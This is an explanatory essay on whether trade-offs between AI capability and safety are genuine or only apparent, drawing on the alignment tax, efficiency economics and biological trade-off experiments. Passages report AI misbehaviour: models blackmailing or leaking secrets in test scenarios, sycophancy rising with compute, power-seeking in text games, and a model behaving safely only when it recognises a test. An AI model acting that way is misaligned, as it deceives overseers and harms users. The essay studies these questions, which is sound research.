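# Estimating how far AI models sit from the frontier between capability and safety

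## What a trade-off frontier is and when a trade-off is genuine

A trade-off frontier, or Pareto frontier, is the limit of what a designer can achieve on several goals at once. At the frontier, improving on one goal means doing worse on another. Engineers have long used the idea to balance, for example, a part's strength against its weight. AI safety researchers now apply it to large language models, which developers want to be both capable, meaning good at the tasks people give them, and safe, meaning unlikely to cause harm.

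Suppose one model refuses more dangerous requests and another writes better code. Either no model could match the best of both, or nobody has yet built the one that does. The scores of the two models look the same in both cases. Methods that might tell the cases apart come from biology, economics and machine learning, and they all rest on a few definitions. (In the AI industry "frontier model" usually means one of the newest and strongest systems. Here "frontier" always means the limit of joint achievement.)

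### Definitions

Each model has a capability score and a safety score, and higher is better on both. The *achievable set* contains every pair of scores that some model could reach under stated limits on compute (processing power), data and training methods, whether or not anyone has trained that model. One pair *dominates* another if it is at least as high on both scores and higher on at least one. The *true frontier* consists of the achievable pairs that no other achievable pair dominates. An *interior* model falls short of the frontier because some achievable pair dominates its scores, so its developer could have raised one score without lowering the other.

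Nobody can observe the true frontier directly, but researchers can draw a *best-practice frontier*, a boundary around the existing models that have scores. Setting aside measurement error and interpolation between models, this boundary may lie well short of the true frontier but cannot lie beyond it, because any model that exists is achievable.

An engineer can measure a combustion device's efficiency by dividing the heat it releases by the maximum the fuel could release. Schools and other public programmes have no such known maximum, so *Measuring the efficiency of decision making units* (Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes, 1978) uses the "somewhat less satisfactory" notion of relative efficiency, which rates each school against the others on record. For now, language models must mostly be rated against each other too, because their maximum is also unknown.

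### An example with five models

The scores below are invented.

| Model | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 90 |
| B | 80 | 80 |
| C | 90 | 50 |
| E | 56 | 70 |
| F | 85 | 90 |

None of A, B and C dominates another, so together they look like a trade-off. Going from A to B adds 20 points of capability and lowers safety by 10, while going from B to C adds only 10 points of capability and lowers safety by 30. A and B each beat E on both scores, so E's developer can improve on both without sacrificing anything.

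Then another laboratory trains F, which equals A on safety, is 25 points more capable than A, and beats B on both scores. F therefore dominates A and B, so the choice between them was an *apparent trade-off*, a conflict among existing models that a better achievable model removes. F does not dominate C, which is still 5 points more capable. The best-practice frontier now runs between F and C, and moving from F to C gains 5 points of capability but loses 40 points of safety. This conflict may be a *genuine trade-off*, one that holds at the true frontier. It may also disappear next year if someone trains a model that scores 90 on both.

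A single model like F is enough to show that a trade-off was only apparent, but showing that one is genuine requires a claim about every model that anyone could build within the limits, including those nobody has tried. Repeated failure to build a better model is some evidence that a trade-off is genuine, and how strong it is depends on how hard and how widely people searched.

### Genuine under which limits?

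F shows that A and B were interior only if F was built within the same limits. If F's developer used ten times as much compute, A and B may have been on the true frontier for their own compute budget, and the extra compute may have enlarged the achievable set. A claim that a trade-off is genuine is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the compute, data, methods and use to which it applies.

Methods are the hardest of these to define. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025), by researchers at Duke University and Amazon, describes a "fundamental" trade-off in ordinary fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular job, in which performance on the job improves but safety gets worse, even when the training data are harmless. The paper also reports that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers improved reasoning while maintaining or improving safety.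 The conflict was therefore fundamental to one way of training at most. "Methods" can mean either those known today or any possible method, as long as the speaker picks one. A new invention moves the true frontier under the first definition, but under the second it only brings best practice closer to a frontier that already existed.

The trade-offs a model faces also depend on the setting in which people use it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), a survey of open problems, points out that an assistant built for doctors may face different trade-offs from a general assistant that members of the public ask about their symptoms. Trade-offs may also differ between a chatbot and an agent, which takes actions such as running software, or between a model that customers can fine-tune and one they can only query.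 They can also arise at different stages of development. A developer may lose some performance by choosing a more interpretable architecture, filtering the training data aggressively or biasing the finished model towards harmlessness.

### What the two scores measure

"Capability" covers knowledge, reasoning, coding and completing long tasks, and a developer may also care about speed and cost. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, uses "performance" for whichever of these trades off against safety in a given case. It also counts safety as part of performance, since nobody wants an unsafe agent.

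"Safety" is at least as mixed. It can mean refusing harmful requests, avoiding harmful actions, being honest, or behaving well even when a user tries to trick the model (robustness). These do not reduce to one quantity. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected the answers of up to 192 models to eight safety benchmarks and used a statistical technique from educational testing to look for the traits underlying them. One trait explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. The three were strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and a tendency they call contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness (a correlation of 0.01). Even within safety testing, models that did well on two of the tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on a test of answering harmless requests that look dangerous,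 with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77.

Results for agents are just as uneven. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, scored best of 18 models on a test of not carrying out harmful tasks. It also scored worst at recognising harmless records of agent behaviour as harmless, getting only 4% right. Models with higher scores on a general knowledge test tended to judge such records better overall (a rank correlation of 0.71). Yet models with higher combined knowledge scores tended to behave *worse* in fictional scenarios that offered them a chance to blackmail someone or leak secrets (−0.44). The choice of safety score can therefore determine whether a researcher reports that capability helps or harms safety.

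Each pair of scores may therefore have its own frontier. Adding scores also changes which models count as interior. If E, the dominated model in the example, were more honest than A, B and F, nothing in the table would dominate it on all three scores. With enough scores, almost every model is best at some combination, and the frontier no longer distinguishes between them. Averaging the scores into one number can conceal that some tests have stopped being informative, as it does in HELM Safety, a widely known suite of safety tests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) finds that three of the suite's four datasets that might measure refusal of dangerous requests are saturated, so they hardly separate current models any more.

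A poorly chosen score can create a false trade-off. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) objects to measuring an agent's safety by how often it refuses. On that measure, an agent that refuses everything gets a perfect score despite being useless, and an agent can raise its score only by doing less work. Users need an agent that does the job and stays within its proper scope, for instance by deleting only the files they named. The paper concludes that the loss of usefulness measured this way is "an artifact", not a necessary result of making an agent safer.

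That seems right about refusal counts, but some conflicts remain. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) observes that a reviewer may judge GPT-5 worse than GPT-2 because GPT-5 can produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 cannot. If "safe" means *unable* to help with a chemical weapon, knowledge of chemistry raises a model's capability score and lowers its safety score almost by definition, but the conflict is much less obvious if "safe" means *unwilling*. Anwar and colleagues consider models that excel in some fields and by design lack knowledge of others, though they warn that removing knowledge may weaken a model more broadly.

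### The alignment tax

Much of the evidence on language models is reported as an *alignment tax*, the capability lost when a developer makes a model safer by a given method. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score on the same tests afterwards. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike uses the term more broadly, to cover lost performance, the money and effort that alignment takes, and the delay before release. Only lost performance appears in a capability score, so money, effort and delay count among the limits that define the achievable set.

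Suppose a developer starts with a model of capability c₀ and, after safety training, has a model with capability c₁ and safety s. The measured tax, c₀ − c₁, is the capability lost using that particular training method. Let c*(s) be the highest capability of any achievable model with safety of at least s. The unavoidable loss is then c₀ − c*(s). Because the newly trained model is itself achievable, c₁ cannot be higher than c*(s), so the measured tax is at least as large as the unavoidable loss and can be much larger.

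In the example, a developer who retrains C until it behaves like B gives up 10 points of capability to reach a safety score of 80. F shows that a safety score of 90 was possible with a loss of only 5 points, assuming that F kept to the same limits. Real measurements vary in the same way. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026), adding a separate safety monitor lowered one model's score on a knowledge test by 0.4 points, while a safety-trained version of a similarly small model lost 9%. Measuring no loss of capability does not prove that no limit exists, since the conflict may begin only at a higher level of safety than the method reached.

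Anwar and colleagues use the term "safety-performance trade-offs" instead of "alignment tax". They argue that "tax" suggests that whoever pays it receives alignment in return, and that the term also blurs the difference between safety and alignment. They call a system aligned if it is trying to do what its developer intends, and such a system may still cause harm.

### The open question

Anwar and colleagues asked what causes these trade-offs and whether they are fundamental or better methods can overcome them, questions the rest of the research tries to answer. They found the evidence mixed and thought the answer might differ between pairs of scores. Image recognition researchers had struggled for years with a conflict between accuracy and resistance to deliberately misleading images. With language models, by contrast, Constitutional AI, which trains a model using written principles, had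 improved both helpfulness and harmlessness over the standard method of the time. Other researchers argued that safety would require large sacrifices whatever the method.

Scores alone are consistent with too many explanations of a trade-off, so it is wise to ask about causes. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that safety fell steadily as helpfulness rose across its training runs, even though models that do well on both already exist. It leaves open whether the cause is the training method, a shortage of data or a real conflict. The remedy depends on the cause, since more data would fix a shortage but would not resolve a real conflict.

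### Moving the frontier and moving along it

Shah and colleagues write that Google DeepMind aims to "expand the Pareto frontier", which typically means taking a safe design and making it perform better. Occasionally one change improves both safety and performance. For example, models that write out their reasoning before answering solve harder problems, and their written reasoning is easier for people to check. Even with an expanded frontier, cost and complexity often force a developer to pick a single design from it. Shah and colleagues recommend informing that choice by measuring the trade-off in conditions as close as possible to real use.

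Economists have distinguished these two problems since the 1950s. *Farrell Revisited* (Førsund, Kittelsen and Krivonozhko, 2007) explains how Michael Farrell separated technical efficiency from price efficiency. A farm is technically inefficient if it needs more land and labour than the best farms do for the same harvest. A technically efficient farm can still be price inefficient if it uses a needlessly expensive mix of land and labour. Similarly, a model can fall short of the frontier, or sit on it at a point that suits its users badly. More safety research addresses the shortfall, but the choice of point depends on how much each kind of harm and benefit matters, which no capability test can determine.

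In the essay *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, uses the distinction to describe two ways of making AI safer. People can improve safety technology, so that developers gain more safety for the usefulness they give up, or they can raise a developer's "safety budget", the amount of usefulness it is willing to give up.

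Which of these deserves the effort depends on whether the trade-off is genuine. If it is, developers have to decide how much capability to forgo, because no search within the same limits will find a way to avoid the loss. If it is only apparent, the search is worthwhile. The distinction also matters to regulators. Suppose a law requires a safety score of 90. While A is the only model that meets it, the maker of C expects to lose 30 points of capability by complying. Once F exists, the loss is 5 points. A regulator who mistakes best practice for the true frontier will overestimate how much capability developers must give up to meet a strict rule, and one who assumes that every trade-off is only apparent may demand a level of safety that nobody can reach without giving up too much capability.

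Developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques that reduce capability only slightly and fit easily into existing training, as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) notes. But such techniques do not guarantee safer products. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, a teaching tool from a research group on AI governance, starts from a scenario in which a breakthrough lets companies align systems with little sacrifice, every company learns of it, and the systems on the market a few years later are as risky as before. This can happen if developers use the whole gain to increase capability. With a better method, the maker of B might keep safety at 80 and raise capability to 95.

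Outside pressure can limit that temptation, but Redwood Research expects it to distort the choice of safety measures too. A company under pressure from regulators, the public or its own staff will favour the measures that satisfy them, which may be very different from those that add the most safety for a given loss of usefulness.

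## What correlations and selection experiments reveal about trade-offs

The simplest way to look for a trade-off between safety and capability is to score many models on both and check whether one score falls as the other rises. Biologists have long run the same test on animals, expecting, for instance, that animals that put more into their offspring die younger. They have often found no such pattern, or the opposite one. Their explanation matters for AI models too, because it shows how two scores can rise together even when every individual faces a real conflict between them.

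### How a real trade-off can hide

A family that spends more of its income on its house has less left for a car. But families with expensive houses still tend to drive expensive cars, because some families are much richer than others. In 1986 the biologists Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong used a short piece of algebra to describe the same effect in animals.

Each animal in their model acquires an amount of resources, R. It gives a share b to one trait, such as egg production, and the rest, 1 − b, to another, such as flight. The values of the two traits are bR and (1 − b)R, which add up to R, so an animal with a given R can have more of one only by having less of the other.

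Animals differ in how much they acquire and in how they divide it. Suppose that R and b are independent, so that a rich animal is no likelier than a poor one to favour eggs. The covariance of the two traits, which has the same sign as their correlation, is the mean of their product minus the product of their means:

cov = mean(b(1 − b)) × mean(R²) − mean(b)(1 − mean(b)) × mean(R)²

The mean of R² equals mean(R)² + var(R), where var is the variance, and the mean of b(1 − b) equals mean(b)(1 − mean(b)) − var(b). Putting these in and cancelling leaves

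cov = mean(b)(1 − mean(b)) × var(R) − var(b) × (mean(R)² + var(R))

Differences in resources push the covariance up through the first term, and differences in allocation pull it down through the second.

Suppose R has a mean of 10, and b has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the standard deviation of R is 1, the covariance is 0.25 × 1 − 0.01 × 101 = −0.76, a correlation of about −0.60. If the standard deviation of R is 3, the covariance is 0.25 × 9 − 0.01 × 109 = +1.16, a correlation of about 0.35. The sign changes when the standard deviation of R passes 2.04, about a fifth of the mean, even though the trade-off within each animal stays the same.

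Douhard, Douhard and colleagues (2021), in *How much energetic trade-offs limit selection?*, object that assuming independence between R (total resources) and b (the share allocated to one trait) is too restrictive for the range of strategies that animals follow. It is probably too restrictive for AI developers as well. For example, a small developer might split 10 units of effort evenly and get 5 points of capability and 5 of safety, while a large one puts 80% of its 20 units into capability and gets 16 and 4. Comparing the two models suggests that gaining 11 points of capability means losing only 1 point of safety. In fact, each developer gives up one point of safety for every point of capability it gains, and the large developer could have had 10 of both.

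### What biologists find

Two recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, support the warning. *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* (Pilakouta, Hanlon and Smiseth, 2024) summarizes both. Haave-Audet and colleagues found that studies of observable traits often show little or no sign of the expected trade-offs. Chang and colleagues looked for trade-offs in genetic correlations and found none. Genes associated with longer survival tended to be associated with higher values of other life-history traits too.

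Pilakouta and colleagues then describe their own study of burying beetles, which raise their larvae on the carcass of a small animal. Parents that stayed with their brood longer also lived somewhat longer afterwards, the opposite of what would be expected if care used up resources they needed to survive. The researchers conclude that some beetles had acquired more resources before breeding. The evidence for this is modest, because they did not measure those resources directly and the amount of care they saw in a half-hour observation did not predict lifespan.

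Negative correlations are common in some groups. *Proximate Drivers of Migration and Dispersal in Wing-Monomorphic Insects* (Asplen, 2020) cites a review of 68 studies of flight and egg production in insect species whose members all have the same type of wings. Of these studies, 57% found a negative association between the two traits, 23% found none and 13% found a positive one.

When the negative association is missing, either differences in resources have masked the conflict or there is no conflict. Many parasitic wasps, for example, fuel their flight with sugar from nectar but make their eggs from fat they stored as larvae, so flight and eggs may not compete. To distinguish the two cases, Asplen recommends plotting each trait against a measure of resources, such as body fat, and then plotting the residuals, which are how far each insect lies above or below the trend, against each other.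 A downward slope indicates a conflict. In figs, which produce both seeds and the wasps that pollinate them, the expected conflict between the two appeared only after researchers allowed for differences in the figs' resources.

In van Noordwijk and de Jong's model, the method works perfectly if R is known exactly, because the residuals are then equal and opposite. It can fail if the measure of R is rough. When the standard deviation of R is 3, as in the second case above, the measure has to account for about 52% of the variance in R before the correlation between the residuals has the right sign.

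Farm animals show that a conflict can also have a different cause from the one researchers assume. Chickens grow almost five times as fast as they did half a century ago, and as livestock became more productive, their health and fertility suffered. Douhard and colleagues surveyed studies comparing more and less productive breeds and found little support for the idea that breeding had diverted energy from maintaining the body to producing meat, milk and eggs. Selecting animals that needed less feed per unit of product generally did reduce the energy they spent on maintenance, yet their survival and later reproduction did not get worse. The harm to health may therefore not come from a shared energy budget. Similarly, a safety method that lowers a model's capability need not be competing with capability for compute, so adding compute may not help.

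### Safety and capability scores across AI models

For an AI model, R stands for compute, data and the skill of the developer. These vary by far more than a fifth of their mean, so the algebra predicts that safety and capability scores will often rise together across models, even if they conflict at any fixed R. The comparison is loose, since safety and capability do not add up to a fixed total and some changes improve both.

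The best-known study of such correlations is *Safetywashing*, by Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), who worried that developers could present general progress as progress on safety if safety tests mostly measured capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and computed the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that varies most across the models. It accounted for 71% of the variation, and they used each model's position along it as its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test and measured how well the rankings agreed. They repeated the comparison with training compute in place of capability for the 21 models whose compute they could find or estimate.

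The table below gives some of the results. Higher scores always mean safer behaviour, so a negative figure means that more capable models did worse.

| Safety test | What it covers | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising strong AI | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
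| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| BBQ (ambiguous) | Avoiding stereotypes when facts are missing | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's view | −0.67 | −0.67 |

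The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so several safety tests correlated more strongly with capability than the capability tests did with one another on average. Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that tests of moral knowledge behave like capability tests, while tests of what a model tends to do may not. They advise measuring the correlation instead of relying on such distinctions.

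The formula for a score can change how strongly it correlates with accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Across the chat models, one common measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 because it also rewards being right.

None of the positive correlations rules out a trade-off. TruthfulQA scores may correlate highly with capability because the benchmark mostly measures knowledge, in which case the correlation has little to do with safety. But the correlation could be just as high if TruthfulQA measures something that conflicts with capability at a fixed budget, as long as budgets differ enough between models to hide the conflict.

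The sycophancy result is harder to explain away. If R and b are independent, an animal with more resources has more of both traits on average, so neither trait can be negatively correlated with resources. Yet models trained with more compute were more sycophantic. Perhaps developers trained larger models harder to please users, or larger models are better at working out what a user wants to hear. Developers could reverse the first, but the second might be a real conflict between capability and safety.

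These figures are dated, since the strongest models in the study included Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which newer systems overtook long ago. But both positive and negative correlations have persisted, as in the 2026 agent tests by Wang and colleagues described earlier.

### What controlling for compute can fix

Ren and colleagues report the correlations with compute next to those with capability. A researcher could also apply Asplen's method by comparing models' safety and capability after subtracting what compute predicts for each. That would prevent a model from looking both safer and more capable than another only because it is much larger.

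Adjusting for compute would not remove differences in skill. If two developers use equal compute and one has better data and better engineers, its model may well score higher on both measures, and the residuals will again rise together. Compute is also hard to measure. Where no figure was public, Ren and colleagues estimated it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (the word fragments a model learns from). That formula leaves out compute that went into an older model whose answers served as training data, and compute used for reasoning when a model answers a question.

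The bigger problem, which even a perfect measure of resources would not solve, is that the residuals describe only the models developers chose to build. A downward slope among those models may only mean that nobody has tried hard to combine capability and safety. Finding out what is possible at a fixed budget requires deliberately changing one trait and measuring the effect on the other. With AI models, that means experiments such as fine-tuning runs. Biologists can do it with bacteria for more than a thousand generations.

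### Bacteria that reached a line and then passed it

Yi and Dean (2016), in *Phenotypic plasticity as an adaptation to a functional trade-off*, selected the gut bacterium *E. coli* for both growing fast and swimming towards food, each of which takes energy. Five populations from the same ancestor grew in broth for 11.5 hours, until the cultures were nearly full. The researchers then lowered a thin glass tube of fresh broth into a diluted sample of each culture for half an hour, and only the cells that swam into the tube went on to start the next culture. They repeated this cycle 150 times over 11 weeks, or about 1,650 generations. Each week they measured how fast six clones from each population grew and how well they swam towards food, compared with the ancestor.

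Because the researchers had set the rules, they could calculate in advance the fitness of any combination of the two traits. They defined fitness as (s₉ + s꜀)/12, where s₉ is how much a mutant gains on the ancestor during the hours of growth (measured as a change in the logarithm of their ratio) and s꜀ is how much it gains during the half-hour swim. Faster growth brings diminishing returns because every culture slows down as it fills up. The researchers could therefore use the formula to find the best point on any trade-off line between growth and swimming.

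In the first two weeks, swimming towards food improved greatly while few clones grew any slower, so the ancestor was in the interior. From week 2 to week 7, swimming continued to improve but growth declined. The researchers fitted a line to clones of one population from weeks 5 to 7:

difference in swimming towards food = 2.7 − 9.6 × difference in growth rate

A clone whose growth rate was 0.1 per hour lower thus scored almost one unit higher on the swimming measure. One clone lay far from the others, in the upper left corner of the plot. Without it, the slope is −8.1 instead of −9.6, and the line explains 55% of the variation instead of 93%. The slope is still negative, but much of the apparent precision came from that one clone. A fitted line of this kind also runs through the middle of the points, so some points lie beyond it even when no clone has exceeded the limit set by the trade-off.

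The other four populations provide better evidence than the fit. Their pooled data gave a similar line, and all five populations ended up close to the point the formula predicted. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the predicted point depends on the fitted slope and because fitness changed little along the line. Still, Yi and Dean had good reason to call the trade-off "hard-wired" and to attribute it to limited energy.

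Between weeks 7 and 9, the populations' growth rate rose sharply while they remained as good at swimming towards food as before. To find out how, the researchers measured how fast the cells swam at each stage of growth. The ancestor swam fastest while its culture was growing quickly and slowed down as the culture filled up. Clones from the middle of the experiment swam faster than the ancestor almost all the time, which slowed their growth. The late clones swam slowly while they were growing and sped up as the culture filled, shortly before the tube was introduced.

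The sequenced late clone had four mutations. One changed a single amino acid in FliA, a protein that helps switch on more than 40 genes for swimming and navigation. Yi and Dean put the normal and mutant versions of FliA into both the ancestor and the late clone and compared the four strains. The mutation made individual cells swim more slowly early in the cycle, which saved energy and raised the growth rate. Late in the cycle, it raised the fraction of cells that could swim. It had both effects even in the ancestor, which lacked the other three mutations, though those also increased the fraction of swimmers.

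The late clone shared no mutations with a clone that the researchers had sequenced from week 7, so it came from another branch of the population and had not refined that clone's way of swimming fast all the time. The energy a cell spends on swimming at a given moment is still unavailable for growth, but the bacteria no longer spent energy on swimming when it was useless to them. The line was a best-practice frontier. At most, it was the true frontier for bacteria that could not time their swimming to suit the cycle.

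### Why small changes can point the wrong way

Yi and Dean could follow the whole path of a population. A researcher who makes one or two changes to a finished system sees much less, and *A minimal scenario for the origin of non-equilibrium order* (Ravasio, Husain and colleagues, 2024) explains why the results of such changes can mislead.

Suppose a model that scores 80 on both capability and safety sits on the true frontier. Most small changes to a finely tuned system make it worse all round, perhaps taking it to 76 and 74, because few possible versions lie close to the frontier. A researcher who compares the two versions sees capability and safety fall together and concludes that they support each other. The rare change that moves the model along the frontier, say to 84 and 75, would show the trade-off, but a researcher who tries only a few changes will probably miss it.

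Ravasio and colleagues developed the argument to explain a puzzle about the enzymes that copy DNA. Such an enzyme can proofread by cutting out the last letter it added. This takes time, and it sometimes removes a correct letter, so biologists expected accurate enzymes to be slow. Many of the experiments that supported this had compared only a few versions. But a wrong letter also makes the enzyme stall before it can add the next one, for up to a thousand times as long as usual. The time to copy a strand of L letters is roughly

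L × t(μ) + L × μ × τ

where μ is the error rate, t(μ) is the time per letter without stalling and τ is the length of a stall. Proofreading increases t but reduces the number of stalls. When the error rate is high, the second effect is larger and the more accurate enzyme is also the faster one.

The researchers tested this on published measurements of 213 variants of one enzyme. The more accurate variants tended to be more active across a ten-thousandfold range of error rates. The researchers also simulated an enzyme evolving under selection for speed alone, and its error rate still fell.

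The simulation supports their case better than the measurements do. The measurements used the number of DNA copies in a cell as a stand-in for speed. More importantly, most mutations damage an enzyme, and damage can lower both speed and accuracy for the reason Ravasio and colleagues give. The upward trend across all 213 variants is therefore less informative than the outer edge of the cloud, where the best variants lie.

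The starting point matters just as much when someone modifies an AI model. A change to a model below the frontier may improve both its capability and safety scores, much as both traits improved in the first two weeks of Yi and Dean's experiment. Most changes to a model on the frontier harm both scores. Because the scores move together in either case, a few such changes cannot show whether improving one will eventually lower the other.

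### Which way a population moves along the line

A population's position on a frontier may reflect which changes were easy to make as well as which traits brought success. Fraebel, Mickalide and colleagues (2017), in *Environment determines evolutionary trajectory in a constrained phenotypic space*, showed this by selecting *E. coli* for spreading quickly through soft agar, a porous jelly. They placed bacteria in the middle of a plate, waited for the colony to expand, and started the next plate with cells from its outer edge. Spreading depends on both swimming and growth, and a computer model predicted that cells in the fastest-spreading colonies would swim and grow faster.

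No population evolved to both swim and grow faster. On rich food, over 15 rounds, the typical swimming speed rose from 18.7 to 28.7 micrometres per second while the growth rate fell by about 10%. On poor food, over 10 rounds, the growth rate tripled while swimming speed fell from 20.7 to 13.3. Both groups spread faster than their ancestor. Fraebel and colleagues then put single mutations into the ancestor. One raised swimming speed and slightly lowered growth, and another more than doubled growth and lowered swimming speed by about 15%. Because individual mutations showed the trade-off, differences in resources could not have created it.

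To explain the opposite directions, the researchers used a standard equation from genetics in which the change in the traits equals Gβ. Here β describes how much each trait helps the bacteria to spread, and G describes how much mutations tend to change each trait and whether they change the two together. On poor food, β was 0.87 for swimming and 0.49 for growth, so faster swimming helped more. But suppose that mutations can alter growth about three times as easily as swimming, and that the two effects have a correlation of −0.75. Swimming then changes by

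0.09 × 0.87 − 0.225 × 0.49 = −0.03

and growth by

1 × 0.49 − 0.225 × 0.87 = +0.29

Swimming speed declines even though selection favours it, because mutations that speed up growth are plentiful and also slow swimming. Fraebel and colleagues worked out which values of G would fit the directions they had seen, rather than measuring G, so the equation shows that their explanation is possible but doesn't prove it.

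AI developers also move in the directions their methods make easy. If most available techniques raise capability and few raise safety, models may cluster at the capable end of a frontier even when customers would pay for more safety. The same problem makes it harder to infer an animal's tasks from its position among other species, as researchers try to do by fitting flat-sided shapes to trait data.

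None of Fraebel's populations passed the line. The researchers suggest that this is because cells at the edge of a colony need to grow and swim at the same time, whereas Yi and Dean's bacteria needed to do first one and then the other, so they could benefit from switching on a schedule. Fraebel's experiment may also have been too short. Its fifteen rounds on rich food lasted at most 180 generations, while Yi and Dean's populations passed their line after roughly 1,200. At 180 generations, Yi and Dean's populations were still moving towards their line or along it.

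### Why a stable line can give way

Selection experiments fix the problem that van Noordwijk and de Jong identified. All the populations start from the same ancestor and receive the same food, so a lineage that simply had more food can't be mistaken for one that uses food more efficiently. Researchers choose which traits to select for, and they can show that a mutation causes both the gain and the loss by putting it back into the ancestor. A correlation across existing animals or AI models lacks these controls and can't show causation in this way.

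A selection experiment cannot search everywhere. If five populations stop at the same line, that is convincing evidence that the line isn't due to chance mutations. But the populations share an ancestor and a routine, so they amount to one search repeated five times. Similarly, if ten training runs with different random seeds trace the same curve between safety and capability, the training method reliably produces that curve, but a different method may not.

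The bacteria got past their trade-off line by changing when they swam, which neither score recorded. A language model could do something similar by responding to context. A model that becomes more cautious about all chemistry loses useful answers, while one that becomes cautious only when a request points towards a weapon might lose very few. Likewise, a developer could reserve slow and expensive checks for an agent's riskiest actions.

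This depends on a reliable cue. The bacteria had one, because a crowded culture preceded the swim in all 150 cycles of the experiment. But people who want help with a weapon will disguise their requests, and the better they do it, the more of the original conflict returns. A model can also rely on the wrong cue. If it behaves safely only when it recognises a test, it would also seem to have moved beyond the frontier, so anyone who finds a model beyond a long-standing frontier needs to know what its good behaviour depends on.

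## Inferring a frontier from the shape of biological trait data

Yi and Dean knew which two abilities their bacteria needed because they had designed the competition. Biologists who study wild animals or fossils often do not know which tasks mattered, and they can seldom measure how well an animal performed them. Shoval, Sheftel and colleagues (2012) proposed a way around both problems in *Evolutionary Trade-Offs, Pareto Optimality, and the Geometry of Phenotype Space*. They argued that if evolution has produced the best compromises between a few tasks, the animals' measurements should form a simple shape such as a line or a triangle, and biologists should be able to infer the tasks from the animals near its ends or corners. If something similar held for AI models, researchers might find a frontier between capability and safety without first agreeing on how to score either.

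### Trait space and performance space

Biologists can plot beaks in two ways. In *trait space*, the axes are measurements such as beak length and depth. In *performance space*, the axes show how well the beak performs tasks such as cracking seeds or picking pollen from flowers. *Multi-objective optimality in biology*, a textbook chapter by the biologist Uri Alon, compares performance space to the way engineers choose a car design. They plot every possible design by acceleration and fuel economy and keep only those that no other design dominates. Capability and safety scores also measure performance, so the invented models A, B, C, E and F were points in performance space.

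The frontier is the outer edge of the achievable set in performance space, but in trait space it is the set of trait combinations that put an animal on that edge. With three tasks, these combinations can fill a whole triangle. A bird in the middle of the triangle is a generalist, but it is still on the frontier because no achievable beak does every task better. The dominated beaks lie outside the triangle.

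### Why two tasks give a line

Suppose a bird needs its beak both to crack seeds and to pick pollen. Each task has an *archetype*, the combination of traits that performs it best. Call the two archetypes A₁ and A₂, and assume that performance at each task falls with distance from that task's archetype in trait space. The best compromises are then exactly the points on the line segment between A₁ and A₂.

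To see why, take a bird at a point v off the segment, and let v′ be the point of the segment nearest to v. If v′ lies between the archetypes, the line from v to v′ meets the segment at a right angle, so by Pythagoras

|v − A₁|² = |v′ − A₁|² + |v − v′|²

and the same equation holds for A₂. The bird at v is therefore farther from both archetypes than a bird at v′ and worse at both tasks. If v lies beyond one end of the segment, v′ is the archetype at that end, which is again closer to both. Either way, v′ dominates v. With archetypes at (0, 0) and (10, 0), for example, a bird at (4, 3) is 5 units from one and about 6.7 from the other, while a bird at (4, 0) is only 4 and 6 units away.

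We still need to show that nothing dominates a point p on the segment. The distances from p to the two archetypes add up to D, the length of the segment. A bird at least as good as p at both tasks would be no farther than p from either archetype, so its two distances would add up to D or less. Only points on the segment have a sum that small, and every point on the segment other than p is farther than p from one of the archetypes.

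Three tasks give a triangle and four give a tetrahedron. The general name for such a flat-sided shape with corners, in any number of dimensions, is a *polytope*. For k tasks, let F be fitness, an animal's success at leaving offspring, let Pᵢ be its performance at task i, and let dᵢ be its squared distance from archetype Aᵢ. At the fittest point v, no small change in the traits brings any first-order gain, so

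Σ (∂F/∂Pᵢ) × (∂Pᵢ/∂dᵢ) × 2(v − Aᵢ) = 0

Solving for v gives a weighted average of the archetypes:

v = θ₁A₁ + θ₂A₂ + … + θₖAₖ

The weights θᵢ are positive and add up to 1, so v lies inside the polytope. Each weight is proportional to how much the task matters for fitness multiplied by how quickly performance at it falls with distance from its archetype. An animal can therefore be close to an archetype because the task is important where it lives, or because performance falls sharply with small departures from that archetype. Shoval and colleagues also point out that if performance falls steeply enough around both archetypes, an animal midway between them does badly at both tasks. Selection then favours specialists, and the middle of the line between the archetypes stays empty.

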